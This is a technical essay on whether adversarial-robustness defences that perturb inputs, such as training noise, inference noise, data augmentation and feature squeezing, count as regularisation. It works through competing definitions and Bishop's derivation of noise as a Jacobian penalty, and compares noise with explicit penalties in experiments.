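# Whether input-perturbation defences count as regularisation

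## The defences and the meanings of regularisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. Many defences also change the input, by adding random noise, training the model on transformed copies, or simplifying the input before the model receives it. The term input-perturbation defence covers all of these, whether they alter the input or the features the model computes from it, and whether they act during training, at inference (when the trained model makes predictions), or both.

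Regularisation is an older subject than adversarial defence. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of its training examples and then do badly on new ones, and methods that counter this are usually called regularisation. Surveys of regularisation list noise and transformed training data among these methods, yet some lists of adversarial defences put regularisation in a separate category from defences that correct the input. Whether an input-perturbation defence is a form of regularisation therefore depends partly on the definition used. It also depends on the mathematics, because some changes to the input have nearly the same effect on training as an extra term in the formula that training minimises, while others have no obvious equivalent of that kind.

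### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in two steps. It computes a score for every class, using a large set of adjustable numbers called the weights, $w$, and then picks the class with the highest score. Training is the search for good weights. It needs a set $\mathcal{D}$ of examples $(x_i, t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the correct label, and an error function $E$ that is large when the network's output $f_w(x_i)$ disagrees with the label. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises, the loss, as

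$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x_i, t_i) \in \mathcal{D}} E\big(f_w(x_i), t_i\big) + R.$$

The term $R$ favours models with some property other than agreement with the labels, such as small weights. It can be zero.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, traces the study of adversarial examples to two independent findings. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade both support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks by searching for a harmful change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon. The changes can be invisible or inaudible. They take little compute to find, but small ones rarely arise by chance. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker who picks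 the direction of the change, a problem that any defence relying on random noise has to address.

The problem makes sense only with a limit on the change, since an attacker without one could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Researchers let the attacker move the input by at most a distance $\varepsilon$. They usually measure distance as Euclidean length or as the largest change to any single coordinate. Under the second measure, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ means that no pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 may change by more than 0.03. A classifier is $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if it gives every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the same class as $x$. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses the name input margin for the length of the smallest change that alters the class.

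Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share on which the model is both correct and $\varepsilon$-robust, so the two are equal when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Attacks may overestimate it, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one, and proofs may underestimate it. The proof takes the form of a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certification are logically independent. A network trained with aggressive augmentation may be hard to fool yet provide no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is easy to certify even when its radii are tiny. A certificate also establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

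### The four defences

Training noise is random noise, usually Gaussian, that the training procedure adds to each example or to the features in an inner layer. The label stays the same, so the network has to give the right answer for points near each example too. The designer normally switches the noise off after training.

Inference-time noise is added when a trained model makes a prediction, so the same photograph can get slightly different scores on two runs. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a design that multiplies a layer's features by random values between 0 and 1, drawn afresh on each pass through the network. The stated reason is that a deterministic network has a fixed pattern of gradients that an attacker can exploit. Randomised smoothing predicts the class that wins a vote over many noisy copies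 of the input.

Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the examples, such as images that have been shifted by a few pixels, rotated or rescaled, while keeping the original labels. The transformation must not change the correct label. In the textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) warn that in character recognition a horizontal flip turns "b" into "d" and a 180-degree rotation turns "6" into "9".

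Non-differentiable preprocessing simplifies the input before it reaches the model, using a step that has no useful derivative. For example, rounding each colour channel to eight levels removes most small changes to a pixel, but turns the few that cross a rounding threshold into larger jumps. A step that maps many similar inputs to one simpler input is called a squeezer, and the defence known as feature squeezing relies on such steps.

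All four are usually measured against adversarial training, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls the most widely used defence. It trains the network on the worst inputs that an attack can find within the limit around each example. The attack only approximates the worst input, so adversarial training carries no guarantee either.

### Two measures of sensitivity

Arguments about these defences often concern how strongly a network's output responds to changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input coordinate changes. One can also take the derivatives with respect to the features of an inner layer. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. For the function $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the Jacobian is the row $(3, 4)$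 and the Lipschitz constant is 5, so a Euclidean step of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5.

The slope in that example is the same everywhere, but for a curved function the two measures can differ. On the interval from 0 to 3, the function $x^2$ has derivative 2 at $x = 1$, but its Lipschitz constant is 6, the steepest slope on the interval. Because the Jacobian describes the function at only one point, a training method that keeps it small at the training examples may leave steep slopes elsewhere. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) therefore describes a penalty on the Jacobian as an approximation to a *local* Lipschitz constraint.

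A known Lipschitz constant yields a certified radius directly. If the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance and the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, then by a theorem that Brau and colleagues set out, no input change shorter than $m / (\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the class. With $m = 1$ and $L = 5$, the radius is about 0.14. The theorem concerns the scores because the predicted class jumps when the input crosses a decision boundary, so it cannot have a finite Lipschitz constant unless it never changes. A "Lipschitz classifier" is therefore a classifier whose scores satisfy the condition.

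### Three meanings of the word

Kukačka and colleagues report that in the older neural-network literature, regularisation meant only a penalty term in the loss. The classic penalty is weight decay, $R(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Its derivative is proportional to the weights, so each training step shrinks every weight by a constant factor and then makes the usual correction for errors. Weights that do little to reduce the error drift towards zero. A penalty more relevant to adversarial defence is the squared size of the Jacobian, $R = \lVert J_{f_w}(x) \rVert_F^2$, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. It steers training towards networks whose outputs change slowly around the data.

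The narrow meaning is still in use. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, open their chapter on regularisation with a penalty on the weights, and widen the discussion to other approaches only afterwards. They explain that the penalty makes the model's predictions depend less on the particular training sample, in exchange for some systematic error. In work on robustness, the narrow usage can be quite strict. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) sorts the defences of language models into four families and reserves the label "regularisation-based" for methods that add terms to the loss. It puts a spell-checker that repairs a tampered sentence before classification in a different family, and by the same criterion a squeezer for images would not count as regularisation.

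Even this meaning has an unclear boundary. For Kukačka and colleagues, a regularisation term may depend on anything except the labels. A penalty on the gradient of the *error* with respect to the input does involve the label, so it belongs to the error term $E$ and not to the regularisation term $R$. Yet *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* cites this same penalty, from Ross and Doshi-Velez, as its example of a regularisation technique for robustness. The two uses differ only in how they classify the penalty, so it seems best to count any penalty added to the training loss as regularisation. Hard constraints are also closer to penalties than they look. Goodfellow and colleagues show that penalising the size of the weights amounts to confining them to a region, although we cannot tell directly from the strength of the penalty how large the region is.

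Goodfellow and colleagues' own definition is wider. They define regularisation as "any modification we make to a learning algorithm" that is intended to reduce its generalisation error but not its training error, so it need not involve a penalty. Generalisation error is the expected error on new inputs. Researchers estimate it by the error on a test set, and Kukačka and colleagues quote the definition with "test error" in its place. For adversarial defences, the important words are "learning algorithm", because a change made after learning has finished does not obviously modify one.

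*Regularization*, a 2015 draft of the textbook's chapter, defined regularisation as any component of the "model, training process or prediction procedure" that is there to make up for the limits of the training data. Noise at inference could have qualified under that definition. The published definition does not mention prediction, but the chapter still counts ensemble methods, which combine several hypotheses that explain the training data, as regularisation. The book thus separates learning from prediction less clearly than its definition suggests, and a defender of randomised smoothing could argue that this method, which also aggregates many answers, should count too.

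Kukačka and colleagues found the textbook definition slightly too restrictive for a different reason. Some methods commonly called regularisation also reduce the training error, as weight decay did in AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. They instead define regularisation as "any supplementary technique that aims at making the model generalize better", that is, produce better results on the test set.

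The broad and narrow meanings have both been in use for years. Liang's Princeton lecture slides, *Deep Learning Basics*, give both on one slide, defining regularisation in general as any method to prevent overfitting or help the optimisation, and specifically as additional terms in the training objective that do so. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) assume the broad meaning in their survey, *Regularisation in neural networks*, and classify data augmentation and noise injection as "data-based strategies". *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) separately distinguishes explicit from implicit regularisation and classifies augmentation as implicit.

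### How wide the broadest definition is

The taxonomy of 2017 starts from the loss and lists everything in the training procedure that can influence which weights come out: the training data, the network architecture, the error function, the regularisation term and the optimisation procedure. Each becomes a branch of regularisation. The defences at issue here fall mostly under data, where Kukačka and colleagues describe every method as a transformation with parameters that may be random or fixed. Their tables record what each method transforms, how it sets the parameters, and whether it acts in training, at test time or in both phases. Some of the entries are these:

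| Entry in the taxonomy | What it alters | How it sets the change | Phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise on the input | Input | Random | Training |
| Gaussian noise on hidden units | Inner features | Random | Training |
| Rigid and elastic image transformations | Input | Random | Training |
| Training with adversarial examples | Input | By optimisation, within a limit | Training |
| Test-time dropout | Input and inner features | Random | Test |
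| Test-time image transformations | Input | Random | Test |
| Handcrafted preprocessing, such as SIFT | Input | Deterministic | Training and test |

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network, and the test-time version keeps doing this during prediction to approximate a probabilistic model. Test-time image transformations classify several altered copies of one picture and pool the answers, which is close in form to randomised smoothing. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, is a deterministic method from 1999 for turning an image into a set of local descriptors. A squeezer would fit in the same row, since the entry reads "any handcrafted data preprocessing".

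Kukačka and colleagues appear to separate the data transformations they consider regularisation from those they don't. They mark a further row, on making adversarial examples to fool a network at test time, "not for regularization". The other test-time rows have no such remark, so they presumably do count as regularisation.

The paper's definition of regularisation includes methods that act only at test time, which is hard to reconcile with the argument behind its taxonomy. That argument identifies the five branches as elements "responsible for the value of the learned weights", and a transformation applied only at test time cannot influence weights that training has already fixed. The paper is therefore weaker support for calling inference-time defences regularisation than its tables suggest. It shows that the term can be used that broadly, but offers no mechanism by which noise at inference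 would do what a regulariser does.

### Where the definitions part

The same defence may count as a change to the learning algorithm when it is used in training but not when it is used only at inference. Training noise and data augmentation change the weights that training finds, while noise added only at inference leaves them unchanged. A squeezer can be used either way. Adding one to a finished model alters no weights, but a model that also trains on squeezed inputs will learn different ones.

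What counts as part of the learning algorithm is also partly a matter of choice. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, people usually treat a generally applicable operation, such as adding Gaussian noise, as part of the algorithm, and an operation specific to one domain, such as randomly cropping an image, as a separate preprocessing step. By that convention, adding noise falls within the definition, but reducing colour depth, which makes sense for little besides images, probably does not. Kukačka and colleagues concede that when a system computes $f_w(\tau(x))$, where $\tau$ is a transformation of the input, whether to call $\tau$ preprocessing or the network's first layer is a matter of taste and purpose.

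Whether a defence can be written as a penalty is a mathematical question and depends less on judgement. The table of penalty terms in the 2017 taxonomy lists the Jacobian penalty as nearly, but not exactly, equivalent to noise on the inputs. It lists tangent prop, which penalises the derivative in the directions of known transformations such as small rotations, as the counterpart of simple data augmentation. Noise added only at inference has no equivalent penalty, because there is no training loss at that stage to add one to. The derivations that turn a change of input into a penalty rely on differentiation, which is a problem for rounding because its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.

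Both broad definitions mention performance on unseen data, but neither requires a technique to improve it. Goodfellow and colleagues refer to what a modification is *intended* to do, and Kukačka and colleagues refer to what a technique *aims at*. This wording is sensible, because a definition based on results would be unworkable. Weight decay, for example, would count as regularisation on some datasets and not on others. Opperman and colleagues tested a range of standard techniques on ten datasets with two types of network and found that in many cases they hindered performance. Penalty terms helped only on the numerical datasets, and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, helped only on the images.

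A definition by purpose, however, is also hard to apply to adversarial defences. Their designers usually want robust accuracy and may accept lower clean accuracy to get it; *Does Order Matter* notes that some variants of adversarial training make this trade-off explicit. A defence that lowers clean accuracy still aims at better generalisation if the unseen data include altered inputs. Kukačka and colleagues appear to read their definition this way, since they list training with adversarial examples as a method and suggest that strong adversarial examples may call for better regularisation techniques. On a stricter reading, where unseen data means fresh samples from the same source as the training set, such a defence would not meet the definition.

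### What depends on the answer

Whether a defence counts as regularisation determines which theory can be used to predict its behaviour. If training noise acts as a penalty on the Jacobian, its benefit is stored in the weights. That benefit should persist after the noise is turned off, grow or shrink with the noise variance, and appear as smaller derivatives in the trained network. That network is an ordinary differentiable function, so gradient-based attacks are a reasonable test.

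None of this applies to noise added only at inference. Such noise leaves the derivatives of the underlying network unchanged, so measuring them would reveal nothing about the defence. Any protection has to come from the randomness of the outputs or from averaging over them. An attacker who computes one noisy gradient may fail where an attacker who averages many succeeds. Only an adaptive evaluation can separate the two cases, because it tests the defence with attacks designed by someone who knows how it works.

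The danger with a squeezer is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are missing or useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. A rounding step has a slope of zero, which stops a gradient attack. Anyone who thinks of the squeezer as a regulariser could take that zero as evidence that the model is smooth and insensitive, when the attacker may only need a method that doesn't use the derivative. According to Brau and colleagues, input transformations, denoising front ends and similar empirical defences generally work against known attacks when they are proposed, but stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later weaken them.

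## Noise in training as a penalty on sensitivity

Of the four defences, training noise has the best claim to be regularisation, even in the narrow sense, because averaging the loss over the noise produces an implicit penalty. This result is exact for linear regression but approximate for neural networks, and most of the disagreement is about when the approximation is good enough.

### Linear regression

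A linear regression model predicts a number from an input $x$ by a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Suppose that training adds a fresh random vector $\epsilon$ to the input each time, with independent Gaussian coordinates of mean zero and variance $s^2$. The prediction becomes $w \cdot x + w \cdot \epsilon$, and its squared error against the label $t$ is

$$(w \cdot x - t)^2 + 2(w \cdot x - t)(w \cdot \epsilon) + (w \cdot \epsilon)^2.$$

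Over many draws the middle term averages to zero, because $\epsilon$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The last term averages to $s^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$, since the coordinates of the noise are independent and their cross-products cancel. The expected error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot (x + \epsilon) - t)^2\big] = (w \cdot x - t)^2 + s^2 \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $s = 0.1$, the squared norm of $w$ is 25 and the penalty is $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$. The penalty is the same for every input and does not depend on the label. It is weight decay with $\lambda = 2s^2$, which statisticians call ridge regression. It is also a penalty on the squared Jacobian, because the Jacobian of $w \cdot x$ is the row $w$. The noise can be of any size and need not be Gaussian, since the calculation uses only its mean and variances.

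The penalty mainly shrinks weights on coordinates that hardly vary in the data. For example, suppose there is a single input $x$ and the labels follow $t = 3x$ exactly. Least squares with noisy inputs gives a slope of $3m/(m + s^2)$, where $m$ is the average of $x^2$ over the data. At $s = 0.1$, the slope falls only to 2.97 if $m = 1$, but it halves to 1.5 if $m = 0.01$. This shrinkage helps somewhat against an attacker, because a large weight on a coordinate that hardly varies lets a small change to the input have a large effect on the output.

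There is an exact result for curved models too, as long as the loss is the squared error. The average squared distance of a random quantity from a fixed number equals the squared distance of its mean from that number, plus its variance. Applied to a noisy prediction, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + \epsilon) - t)^2\big] = (\bar f(x) - t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x + \epsilon)\big],$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average output over the noise. The variance looks like a proper penalty. It is never negative, it does not depend on the label, and it measures how far the output moves when the input does. The complication is that the error term now concerns $\bar f$ rather than $f$. For a linear model the two are the same function, but for a curved one they differ.

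Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analysed a case between the linear model and a full neural network. Their model has two layers, but the first is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The output is linear in those weights, so its variance is a quadratic penalty on them, a weighted form of ridge regression. The activation function also changes, consistent with replacing $f$ by $\bar f$. The result does not require small noise, but it does require the number of noisy copies of each example to grow without limit, and it rests on a conjecture that they checked by simulation but did not prove. In one simulation, with noise as large as the inputs and 180 noisy copies of each example, noisy training performed about as well as training with the explicit penalty.

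### Bishop's derivation for neural networks

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, treated networks in which every layer learns. The argument is easiest to follow with one input and one output. If the noise is small, a Taylor series approximates the noisy output by the slope and curvature of the function at the clean input:

$$f(x + \epsilon) \approx f(x) + \epsilon f'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 f''(x).$$

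Put this into the squared error, average over the noise, and drop everything smaller than $s^2$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + \epsilon) - t)^2\big] \approx (f(x) - t)^2 + s^2 \Big[ f'(x)^2 + \big(f(x) - t\big) f''(x) \Big].$$

With many inputs and outputs, the squared slope becomes the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, and the curvature term becomes a similar sum over outputs and input coordinates. Bishop's formula has an overall factor of one half, which is only a convention, and a further half on the curvature term, which appears to be a slip. The expansion gives that term a factor of 1, as Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) also found in *Adding noise to the input of a model*. This does not affect Bishop's conclusion, because the curvature term later drops out.

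The squared-slope term penalises sensitivity, as intended. The curvature term can offset that penalty, because it multiplies the curvature by the prediction error, and either can be negative. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 1 and the slope and curvature are both 2. If the label is 1, the prediction error is zero and the noise adds a penalty of $4s^2$. If the label is 3, the curvature term is $-4s^2$ and cancels the penalty completely. If the label is 5, the curvature term is $-8s^2$, and noise with $s = 0.1$ lowers the expected squared error from 16 to about 15.96. This happens because the curve bends upwards, so noise raises the average output slightly, bringing it closer to the label.

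For the same reason, the approximate loss has no lower bound. Minimising it directly could drive it towards minus infinity by making the function bend upwards ever more sharply wherever the prediction is too low. Bishop therefore considered the formula unsuitable as the basis of a training algorithm. Training with actual noise does not have this problem, since an average of squared errors cannot fall below zero. The formula goes wrong because the Taylor series no longer describes a function that bends so sharply.

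Bishop then showed that the curvature term is negligible near the minimum. He assumed unlimited data, in which the same input may occur with different labels, and a network flexible enough to represent the best possible function. Without noise, that function returns the average label at each input, $\langle t \mid x \rangle$. With noise, the best function differs from this average by an amount proportional to $s^2$. Averaged over the labels, the curvature term is

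$$s^2 \big(f(x) - \langle t \mid x \rangle\big) f''(x),$$

and since the bracket is itself proportional to $s^2$, the whole term is proportional to $s^4$. At $s = 0.1$ the two powers are 0.01 and 0.0001. Only the squared slope survives at the order of $s^2$, so the effective loss for a network with many inputs and outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2\big] + s^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert J_f(x) \rVert_F^2\big].$$

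Individual predictions do not have to match their labels. If an input is labelled 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the best prediction is 0.5, and the errors of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ cancel when they multiply the same curvature.

Bishop proved that the two losses have the same minimum, to this order in the noise. They differ elsewhere, so the proof does not show that training with noise and training with the penalty pass through the same weights during training. He also described a third way to find this minimum, which is to train without noise or penalty and then compute a small correction to the trained weights from the derivatives of the penalty.

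The Tikhonov regularisation in Bishop's title is a family of penalties on the squared derivatives of a function. The mathematician Andrey Tikhonov introduced them for problems that have no stable solution without such a penalty. Bishop's penalty is a general form of these, weighted by the density of the data. Reed and Marks (1999) pointed out in *Neural Smithing* that, because of this weighting, noise reduces the gradient at the training points, while regularisation usually aims to reduce it for all inputs.

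The remaining penalty, unlike the full expression, does not contain the label, so it meets even Kukačka and colleagues' condition for a regularisation term.

For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The same argument works, but the penalty acquires a weight. In Bishop's version, a network computes a probability $y$ from a score $a$, and the noise adds, to leading order,

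$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, y(1 - y) \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

(He wrote it with the derivatives of $y$, and this is the equivalent form for the score.) The factor $y(1-y)$ is 0.25 when $y = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $y = 0.99$, so a given slope in the score adds about 25 times less to the penalty at the more confident prediction. A classifier can therefore reduce its penalty by becoming more confident as well as by becoming flatter.

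### The conditions

Bishop's result requires small noise, enough data and capacity for the network to learn the average label, and a function smooth enough for a Taylor series. Each of these conditions can fail in practice, with different consequences.

How closely the Jacobian penalty matches the effect of noise depends on the size of the noise, as $f(x) = x^2$ again shows. At $x = 1$ with label 1, the noise adds $4s^2 + 3s^4$ to the expected error. The penalty is the first term, so it contributes 0.04 and leaves a remainder of 0.0003 at $s = 0.1$, but at $s = 1$ it contributes 4 and leaves 3. Rifai and colleagues carried the expansion further and found, among other terms, a penalty on the squared second derivatives that grows with the fourth power of the noise level. Larger noise therefore discourages curvature as well as slope, although some of the other terms at that order can have either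 sign.

Noise that is small in each coordinate can still be large overall. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with $s = 0.1$ typically moves it by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. An attacker who may change each value by at most 0.03 can move the image by at most 1.7.

When the noise is too large for a Taylor series, noisy training can instead be described through kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels and gives nearby examples more weight. Koistinen and Holmström (1991) made this connection in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*. If a network could represent any function, minimising its average squared error under Gaussian noise would produce exactly this weighted average, whatever the size of the noise. Suppose the training set has two examples, an input of 0 with label 0 and an input of 1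 with label 1. With $s = 0.1$, the best function returns almost exactly 0 at the input 0. With $s = 0.5$, it returns about 0.12, because the other example now has some influence there. The noise still trades fit for smoothness, as a regulariser should, but the Jacobian at the training points no longer describes the trade-off.

The condition about data is harder to satisfy. In a finite training set most inputs occur once, so the average label at such an input is its own label. The curvature term then vanishes only if the network nearly fits the training set, which *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) assumes when it restates the equivalence. Otherwise the term remains, and noise may favour curvature. Hua, Lowey and colleagues (2006), in *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data*, credit Guozhong An with the objection that the term Bishop omitted can be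 positive or negative, and can be ignored only when the network fits well or is very smooth. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, concluded that the penalties from input noise are "related to, but distinct from" those of the usual regularisation methods.

In An's simulations, input noise improved generalisation on both the regression and the classification problem. Weak noise on the network's output, by contrast, only adds a constant to the loss, so it cannot help. This difference is a useful check on the theory, because randomness alone does not regularise. The noise has to pass through the function for the loss to depend on the function's slope.

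The penalty describes the later stages of training best, because early predictions are poor and the prediction errors in the curvature term are therefore large. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), which concerns a decoder that reconstructs speech from brain recordings, derives a pure Jacobian penalty only if the decoder is nearly linear in the directions of the noise or the gradient of the loss is close to zero. That gradient gets closer to zero as training converges.

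Noise can also help when Bishop's conditions do not hold. Hua and colleagues simulated classification problems with 10 to 100 training examples and found that noise was typically more beneficial for the smaller samples, where the assumption of ample data is least accurate. Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on 31 points, with and without Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The boundary between the classes was contorted without noise and much smoother with it, after the same amount of training from the same starting weights. These results support calling noise a regulariser in the broad sense, but they are weaker evidence that the Jacobian penalty correctly explains its effect.

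As for smoothness, many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above, and its curvature is zero everywhere except at the bend. At an input of $-0.05$ both slope and curvature are zero, so the formula predicts that noise has no effect. But noise with $s = 0.1$ pushes the input past the bend about 31% of the time. If the label is 0, this adds about 0.002 to the expected squared error, compared with 0.01 for a unit whose input is well above zero. The formula is only modestly wrong here because the bend is mild, whereas for a step function the expansion fails altogether.

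Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, explained this condition through the heat equation. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise blurs it as the spread of heat blurs an initial pattern of temperatures. The blurred value at a point depends on the function all around that point, while a Taylor series uses only derivatives at that point. They concluded that the approximation's quality depends on the network's global smoothness, and suggested combining noise with an explicit smoothness penalty.

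### Noise in the hidden layers

Noise can also enter the features that a network computes on the way to its output. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the penalty for a network with Gaussian noise on the input and on every hidden layer. Averaged over the training examples, its main part is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} s_k^2\, \mathrm{Tr}\big( J_k(x)^{\mathsf T} H(x)\, J_k(x) \big).$$

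Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $k$ indexes them from the input (layer 0) to the last hidden layer. The noise at layer $k$ has variance $s_k^2$. $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the network's final scores with respect to the features of layer $k$, so $J_0$ is the ordinary Jacobian with respect to the input. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

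A noise vector $\epsilon_k$ at layer $k$ moves the scores by roughly $J_k \epsilon_k$. Movements in opposite directions are equally likely, so any first-order effect on the loss averages out. The remaining effect comes from the loss's own curvature and equals $\frac{1}{2}(J_k\epsilon_k)^{\mathsf T} H (J_k\epsilon_k)$, whose average is the term for layer $k$ in the formula's sum. The noise in different layers is independent, so to this order the contributions add up.

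For squared error with the conventional factor of one half, $H$ is the identity matrix, and the penalty reduces to

$$R = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} s_k^2\, \lVert J_k(x) \rVert_F^2.$$

When noise is added only to the input, this is Bishop's penalty. For cross-entropy, the diagonal entries of $H$ are $p_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and the off-diagonal entries are $-p_i p_j$. None of these entries depends on the label, and the resulting penalty cannot be negative.

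In practice Camuto and colleagues simplified the cross-entropy form by keeping only the diagonal entries of $H$, which leaves

$$R \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} s_k^2 \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\, \lVert J_{k,i}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $J_{k,i}$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $i$. They justified this with plots from small trained networks, in which the entries off the diagonal of the relevant products of Jacobians were small. The plots were least convincing for the input layer, which is the layer that matters most against adversarial examples. The two forms can also disagree in principle. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, and the full penalty ignores such a change, but the simplified one does not.

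The full effect of the noise also includes a remainder, which contains everything that $R$ does not capture. Part of it is the curvature term from Bishop's derivation, which involves the network's second derivatives. Bishop removed this term by an argument about the minimum, whereas Camuto and colleagues relied on the finding that very wide networks behave almost linearly early in training, and then measured the remainder. The theorem also covers only the average over the noise. In each training step the network receives a single random draw, and the variation between steps could itself affect training.

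Noise in every layer affects some layers more than others. By the chain rule, $J_0$ is a product of the derivatives from each layer to the next, and $J_1$ is the same product without the first factor. The derivative into a late layer therefore appears in many of the $J_k$, while the derivative into the first hidden layer appears only in $J_0$. Camuto and colleagues concluded that the penalty should be heaviest near the output. As expected, the size of the effective weights in their six-layer ReLU networks fell from layer to layer with noise but not without it. In two-layer networks on image datasets, noise in all layers also made the input Jacobian smaller than noise on the input alone did.

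We can also interpret the penalty in terms of frequency. A function can be written as a sum of waves, and the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega \cos(\omega x)$, whose average square grows as $\omega^2$. A wave with ten times the frequency and the same height therefore contributes a hundred times as much to a penalty on squared derivatives, at least when the data are spread evenly. The theorem of Camuto and colleagues is more complicated because it allows for uneven data, but it similarly shows that the penalty favours functions with little high-frequency content.

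Camuto and colleagues illustrated this by training six-layer networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks with noise of variance 0.1 in each layer learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than networks without noise. They presented this as protection against overfitting, which is reasonable, but the high frequencies in this test were part of the target. A penalty on slopes suppresses fine detail whether it is real or reflects the quirks of a training sample.

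### Experiments that compare noise with the penalty

If noise and the Jacobian penalty do the same work, one should be able to replace the other. Rifai and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST and USPS collections, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 giving the best results. Their error rates on clean test images were as follows:

| Training method | MNIST | MNIST in black and white | USPS |
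| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and Jacobian penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the explicit penalty gave nearly the same error on all three datasets, as the equivalence predicts, and both did better than weight decay. But combining them did slightly better than either alone, which shouldn't happen if noise is just another way to apply the same penalty at a well-chosen strength. Rifai and colleagues had reason to expect this gain, because evaluating the Jacobian penalty at noisy inputs also penalises second derivatives, which keeps the function flat somewhat further from each training point. However, the gain on MNIST was only 12 to 14 test images out of 10,000, which could be due to chance. Rifai and colleagues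 also reported that ReLU networks seemed to benefit less from noise than from the explicit penalty, which fits the problem that kinks pose for the Taylor series.

Similar final error rates are fairly weak evidence, since two different methods might reach them. Camuto and colleagues made more direct tests, first comparing $R$ with the remainder in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, at 250 random initialisations. They added noise of variance 0.1, 0.25, 1 or 4 at each layer and used batches of 32 examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from a dataset of Boston house prices. To estimate the remainder, they averaged the loss over about 1,000 draws of the noise and subtracted both the noiseless loss and $R$. In every case $R$ was larger than the remainder. It also stayed larger in size over the first 100 training steps, averaged over ten networks.

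This shows that $R$ is a major part of the effect, but not that it is nearly all of it, because a remainder almost as large as $R$ would pass the test while contributing close to half of the total. The test also covers only initialisation and early training, when the argument from near-linearity is strongest.

Their other test covers whole training runs. They trained some networks with noise of variance 0.1, others with $R$ added to the loss instead of noise, and others with neither. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the test loss of the networks with the explicit penalty closely followed that of the noisy networks throughout training, for both convolutional and fully connected designs. The networks with neither were clearly different. The result was the same on the Boston house prices dataset. For smaller networks with 32 units per layer, they also tracked the trace of the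 matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how sharply the loss curves at the current weights. The noise and the penalty gave almost the same results on this measure throughout training.

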